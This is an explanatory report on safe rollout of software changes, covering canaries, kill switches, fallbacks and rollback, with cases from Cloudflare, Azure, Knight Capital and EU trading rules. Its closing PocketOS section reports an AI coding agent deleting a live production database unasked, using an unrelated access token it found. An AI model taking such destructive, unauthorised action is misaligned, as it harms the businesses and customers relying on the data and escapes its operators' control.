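Cloudflare chooses the order in which its customers receive a change. Putting free customers first is defensible, because they pay nothing and an outage affecting them usually costs Cloudflare less. It may still cost the customer a great deal, for example if a small charity is collecting donations that day. Microsoft similarly suggests that organisations using its Defender security software put "lower-valued assets" in the earlier groups. That is easier to justify, because the organisation that chooses the order also bears the loss.

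Paying the sites that go first, or rotating which sites those are, is a weaker answer for a chain of clinics, because patients bear the early risk. Such a chain should test a change much more thoroughly before the first clinic receives it, and ask patients for consent if it could affect their treatment.

### Canaries that differ from the rest

The sites where a failure would do the least harm may not resemble the others. Meyers recommended early access for test machines, which may not run the same programs as a hospital's live systems. Cloudflare's free customers wouldn't encounter a fault in a feature that only paying customers can use.

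Random selection helps, but a small sample can still miss an uncommon type of site. If 30 of the grocery chain's 600 stores have an older type of till that can't read a new price file, a random canary of six has only a 27% chance of including one of them. A canary of 60 has a 96% chance. The chain could instead make sure at least one canary store has the older till, but this works only for differences that somebody knows about.

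For the others, monitoring has to continue after the early stages. Li and colleagues describe a release that failed only in a region in southern France, late in the rollout, because the new software exposed an incompatibility that another component had introduced there. Release managers usually assume a change is sound by that stage. Gandalf was still monitoring the release, and the fault affected only three customer subscriptions.

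### When one store affects another

Comparing stores works only if the change in one doesn't affect the others. Suppose a canary store cuts its prices and sells 10% more, but all the extra customers come from an equally large neighbour in the comparison group, which sells 10% less. The comparison shows a gap of about 20%, although the chain has sold nothing extra.

The chain could avoid this by putting whole towns in the canary, so that neighbouring stores change together. But neighbouring stores share the same weather and local holidays, so each one adds less information. If the sales of six neighbouring stores have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as three independent stores, and the smallest drop the chain can reliably detect in a day rises from 23% to about 32%.

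Some harms appear only at full scale. If new software makes six stores order 20% more milk, the warehouse can easily supply them, but if all 600 stores do the same, the warehouse runs out. The shortage would not show up in any results from the first six stores, so somebody should also calculate in advance what would happen if every store behaved as they did. Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests was a similar case.

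### Harms that take months

A new pricing model that charges slightly more might raise profit for a month, then slowly drive customers away. By the time they leave, every store has the new model, so the chain has no stores on the old one for comparison.

One solution is to leave some stores on the old model after the rollout. The formula gives the same result whichever group is smaller, so keeping 60 stores on the old model is as informative as moving only 60 to the new one. Over four weeks, the comparison could detect a drop of about 1.4%. Those 60 stores miss out if the new model is better, so the chain should set an end date, preferably several months away for a change that could affect customers' loyalty.

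### Urgent changes

People are most likely to skip the stages when they are in a hurry, as Cloudflare did in December 2025 while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. They can also skip them during routine maintenance. Azure Front Door's protection system had blocked some faulty data, but on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the service's larger outage, engineers bypassed that system during a manual clean-up. The data spread beyond the canary and disrupted about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires clean-up work to go through the same stages as any other change.

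Resuming a paused update can also cause problems. After another Azure incident, Microsoft said it was changing its process so that paused updates restart in stages instead of on many network gateways at once.

Checks can sometimes stay in place even when a change is urgent. In early 2018, Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly to fix Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws. It kept using Gandalf, its system for catching faulty updates, but adjusted it to miss as few problems as possible and assigned enough engineers to investigate the extra false alarms.

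The grocery chain would face the same choice when it corrects the $2 price. If all 600 stores have the wrong price, testing the correction in six stores for four hours would cost another $213,840 in the other 594, almost as much as the original mistake. A five-minute test would cost $4,455 and at least show whether the tills accept the new file. If the correction simply restores yesterday's $20 price, which the tills have already used without trouble, the chain may reasonably send it everywhere at once.

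## Stopping, undoing and falling back

Restoring the $20 price takes one command, but the grocery chain will usually have lost most of the money before anyone sends that command. To stop an error, someone has to notice it, decide what to do, send the correction and get it to every site, and each of these steps takes time.

Suppose the $2 price is live in all 600 stores, which together lose $900 a minute. Somebody notices after 30 minutes, staff take 20 minutes to agree it is a mistake and work out who may reverse it, and the correction takes another 10 minutes to go out. The stores lose $27,000 before anyone notices, $18,000 while staff decide and $9,000 while the correction goes out, for a total of $54,000. But 30 of the stores are offline, and their tills keep charging the last price they received. If they stay offline for six more hours, they lose another $16,200.

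Agreeing in advance who may stop a price, and on what evidence, could cut the decision from 20 minutes to five and save $13,500. A faster network would save less, $8,100, by sending the correction in one minute instead of ten. One employee making two-minute telephone calls would reach all 30 offline stores within an hour, cutting their losses from $16,200 to about $1,400.

### Who can stop it?

A kill switch is a control set up in advance to quickly disable a function or stop a class of actions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that such systems are already standard at refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become dangerous.

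A person can operate the switch, or software can. An automatic switch is called a circuit breaker. It stops an activity when a measurement passes a set limit, and the activity stays off until someone restarts it. A chain can also give staff at each site a local override, which lets them reject what the central system sent. In the grocery chain, any of these would put a product back to yesterday's price:

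| Control | Who may use it | Main weakness | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual switch | Any pricing manager on duty | Somebody has to notice and decide | $600 an hour |
| Circuit breaker | Software stops the price, a named manager restarts it | It reacts only to what it measures | $600 an hour, probably more often |
| Local override | Each store manager, for that store only | The other 599 stores keep the wrong price | $1 an hour |

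The last column assumes, as before, that a correct price change earns each store an extra $1 an hour. A false alarm costs little here because yesterday's price earns nearly as much as today's. If a circuit breaker stops real errors an hour sooner than people would, and each false alarm lasts an hour, the breaker pays for itself as long as at least one alarm in 91 is real.

A switch that closed the tills would be far more expensive. At sales of $5,000 an hour per store, the chain would give up $3 million every hour to prevent a loss of $54,000. The chain should therefore have narrower switches, such as one for a single product and another for the whole pricing model, so that a manager on duty can act on a suspicion without first calling a director.

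Local overrides can also serve as an alarm. If each store manager has a 2% chance of noticing and rejecting the $2 price in the first hour, about 12 of the 600 will reject it, the third after about 15 minutes. A circuit breaker that pauses a price everywhere after three overrides would halve the 30 minutes the chain took to notice. It would also restore some of the checking that employees did incidentally when they changed paper tags.

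### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. It had no circuit breaker for the system that failed, and an attempted rollback made the problem worse. The order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings.

Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was complete if it ran.

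In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no one else checked the work. The staged rollout couldn't reveal the mistake, because orders carrying the signal didn't arrive until the programme began on 1 August.

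That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading long after the orders were complete. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

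When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router almost immediately. Staff had little chance of reacting that quickly by watching a screen that ran late on busy days.

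Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code had done no harm the week before, but incoming orders now carried the signal that activated Power Peg, so those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

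Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. It would also have interrupted the router's normal trading, about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, but that disruption was probably minor compared with losing roughly $10 million a minute.

This was automation without AI. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first enforcement of a rule adopted in 2010 (SEC, 2013). Knight had a warning the October before the failure, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It repaired that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

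### What trading rules require

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, applies to brokers with direct access to the market. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set limits on its total exposure in advance and reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders with implausible prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates. It has to control the financial limits itself, review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

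The European Union requires trading firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, because otherwise it could only cancel everything. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all or any part of the orders at once.

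The regulation also requires the system to switch itself off after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit would probably have stopped Power Peg. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill switch, and the firm must test its emergency arrangements every year.

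Much of this would work for a chain of shops. The grocery chain's $20,000 daily budget for price cuts is the kind of limit Knight lacked, but it works only if exceeding it automatically stops the next price change. The chain should also record which model and which supplier file produced each price, so that it can withdraw the prices from a faulty model or file without changing the rest.

A chain that buys its pricing software needs a way to stop it without the vendor's help. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that trading firms be able to suspend a supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. It also suggests retesting an algorithm when a firm changes how its kill switch works.

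The five-second alert makes less sense in a shop. The grocery chain sells 3,000 packs of the product an hour, or about four every five seconds, too few to reveal a problem. Over five minutes it sells 250, but waiting that long costs $4,500. A chief executive's certificate may not help much either. Knight's chief executive signed one less than five months before the failure, without noticing that it stated only that the company had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that it complied.

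Clinics need a different kind of switch, because stopping can itself do harm. A trading firm that cancels its open orders often loses only some business, but a clinic that switches off its drug-ordering system may leave a patient untreated. Even in trading, the EU requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the positions it leaves behind. A clinic would need staff who can take over by hand and a list of waiting patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. This gives the clinic time to arrange who will do the work when the tool is off.

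### A kill switch that caused an outage

Using a kill switch changes a running system, so it can fail like any other change. In an outage on 5 December 2025, turning off a testing tool caused errors for customers who made up about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch that reached every server within seconds.

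Cloudflare had used this switch before and followed the written procedure, but had never used it on a rule that ran a second set of rules, as the testing tool's rule did. The software correctly skipped the rule. A later step then looked for the rule's results, found none and returned an error. The fault had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's proxy and its managed set of firewall rules. Cloudflare doesn't attribute any of this to AI.

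The change went out at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, 21 minutes after the alerts, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12. Cloudflare says it identified the problem soon after the change, and it wrote in its later resilience plan that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both this outage and November's. Engineers may therefore have spent much of the 21 minutes getting access.

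Cloudflare could have turned the testing tool off gradually, because nobody needed it to disappear within seconds. Snapstone, Cloudflare's newer system for staged releases, can handle switches of this kind. A switch that stops ongoing harm must be fast, but Google's red-button took about 40 minutes to reach every region in June 2025.

A company can't use such a switch in stages during an emergency, so it has to test the switch beforehand on each type of function it might need to turn off. By testing on a spare till, the grocery chain might find that disabling its pricing model leaves tills waiting indefinitely for a price.

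### Getting in during an outage

Cloudflare uses its own security products to protect its internal tools. If an outage disables those products, engineers can lose access to the tools they need to end it. Before the outages, only a handful of people at Cloudflare had "break glass" access, which bypasses the usual checks in an emergency, and it covered only some of the tools.

The company has since created backup access to 18 key services and emergency scripts for using it. After exercises with small teams, it held a drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 staff. It also set up a team to update customers at regular intervals during an outage, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even if there is nothing new to report.

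A drill is a sensible test because people easily forget a procedure they have never used. But Cloudflare has given no times from the drill, so it is hard to say how many of December's 21 minutes the new access would have saved. Wider emergency access also gives attackers another possible way around the usual checks. A company can reduce that risk by recording every use and alerting a second person each time.

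The grocery chain could easily have the same circular problem. If a network failure also disables the pricing managers' logins and the list of store telephone numbers, nobody can phone the 30 offline stores. A printed list in the office would fix the problem with the telephone numbers.

### What a site does without good instructions

A site that receives bad instructions, or none, can fail stale by keeping the last good settings, fail open by continuing without the function, or fail closed by stopping.

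Cloudflare now makes its software fail stale where possible, meaning that it keeps its old settings when new ones are bad. If there are no old settings, the software fails open where reduced service is better than none, and closed where it isn't. If the bad bot-detection file of November 2025 arrived today, the software would reject it and keep using the old one. Without an old file, it would let visitors through unchecked.

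A chain can make the same choice for each of its functions:

| Function | Fail stale | Fail open | Fail closed | Usual first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Charge the last good price | Let the cashier enter a price | Stop selling the product | Stale |
| Ordering | Repeat last week's order | Let staff order without the forecast | Order nothing | Stale for fresh food, closed for goods that keep |
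| Medicine dispensing | Use the last copy of the patient's record | Dispense without the safety check | Hold the medicine for a pharmacist | Closed |

Yesterday's price is rarely far wrong, but it can be hard to tell which price was the last good one. If the tills have wrongly charged $2 since the morning, a till that keeps its latest price will keep charging $2. Azure Front Door had this problem in October 2025, when it saved faulty settings as its "last known good" copy. The grocery chain could count a price as good only after a full day on sale without an alarm, and keep several older price lists in case the latest is bad. Old prices should also expire, because a weekend offer could otherwise continue for a month. If a product is recalled, the tills should refuse to sell it instead of falling back to an old price.

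For orders, the best fallback depends on how long the goods last. Repeating last week's milk order is usually better than having no milk, even if the quantity is slightly wrong. A store with three weeks' supply of tinned tomatoes can order nothing and wait for the repair. Repeating an order is risky after a holiday, when last week's sales are a poor guide, or if last week's order was the mistake. The chain could use the average of the last four weeks instead, and stop repeating orders after a few days.

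Dispensing medicine is more dangerous. Yesterday's copy of a patient's record may lack an allergy that a doctor entered this morning, so neither failing stale nor failing open is safe. The dispensing machine should stop and leave the decision to a pharmacist. Staff must still be able to reach the medicine by hand and check the patient's history another way, because a patient who needs insulin today can't wait for a software repair.

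Falling back to manual checks requires enough staff. If a chain has 50 clinics that each fill 20 prescriptions an hour, and a manual check takes three minutes, the chain needs 50 pharmacists at work during the outage. One pharmacist at each clinic could keep up, but a small central team would soon have a queue like the one Waymo's cars faced in San Francisco.

A system can also fail closed without anyone choosing this, as when some Cloudflare customers' rules treated a missing bot score as a low one.

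### Rollback and repair

Rollback returns a system to its last known good state, but it doesn't reverse the error's effects on customers, suppliers and bank accounts. Correcting those is a separate job that often takes much longer. After Knight stopped its router, the company still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and its loss came from those.

In the grocery chain, how much needs repairing depends on the action. If a mislabeled file has sent every store 400 packs instead of 40, restoring the old settings prevents a second oversized delivery, but each store still has 360 extra packs. At $15 each, they cost $5,400 a store, or $3.24 million across the chain, unless the supplier takes them back.

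Small overcharges can cost more to refund than they brought in. If the chain charges $22 instead of $20 for one hour, it owes 3,000 refunds of $2, or $6,000. If each refund takes $5 of staff time, handling them costs another $15,000. The chain may also have no way to find customers who paid cash.

Before rolling back a faulty system, staff should save a record of what it did, because the rollback may erase the list of orders and payments they need to correct. They should also roll back only what was wrong. If 2,000 prices changed overnight and one was wrong, restoring the entire old list would also reverse 1,999 good changes.

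### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

A deletion can be rolled back only if a copy of the data survives. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. Crane, the founder, wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before he got the data back.

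The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment when it had a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file, a digital key that PocketOS had created to manage its web addresses but that also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for a person to stop it with a kill switch.

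The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, so all later bookings were missing. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients of PocketOS were also missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

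The loss turned out to be temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane had believed the backups were gone, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. The bookings were missing for about three days, including the Saturday when customers were at the counter.

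AI played a direct part in this failure because the agent chose to delete the volume without being asked. Crane later asked it why, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems produce such text from patterns, without truly understanding the consequences of their actions. The reply is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong.

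Two things unrelated to AI made the agent's decision so damaging. One was the token, which gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious.

The other was the speed of the deletion. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case a user changed their mind, but it immediately erased those deleted by a software command. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for data from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A faulty script with the same token would have done as much damage as the agent.

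Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions by software now also become final only after 48 hours. This delay would probably have saved PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It protects data less when people seldom look at it. If an agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before office staff return. A company could choose a delay longer than its longest closure, but it would pay to store deleted data for longer.

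A company should also keep a backup with a different supplier, under a login that its agents can't access. The older the backup, the more data the company has to rebuild after a deletion. A rental firm that takes 40 bookings a day would have to re-enter about 3,600 of them if its backup were three months old, but at most 40 if it backed up daily.
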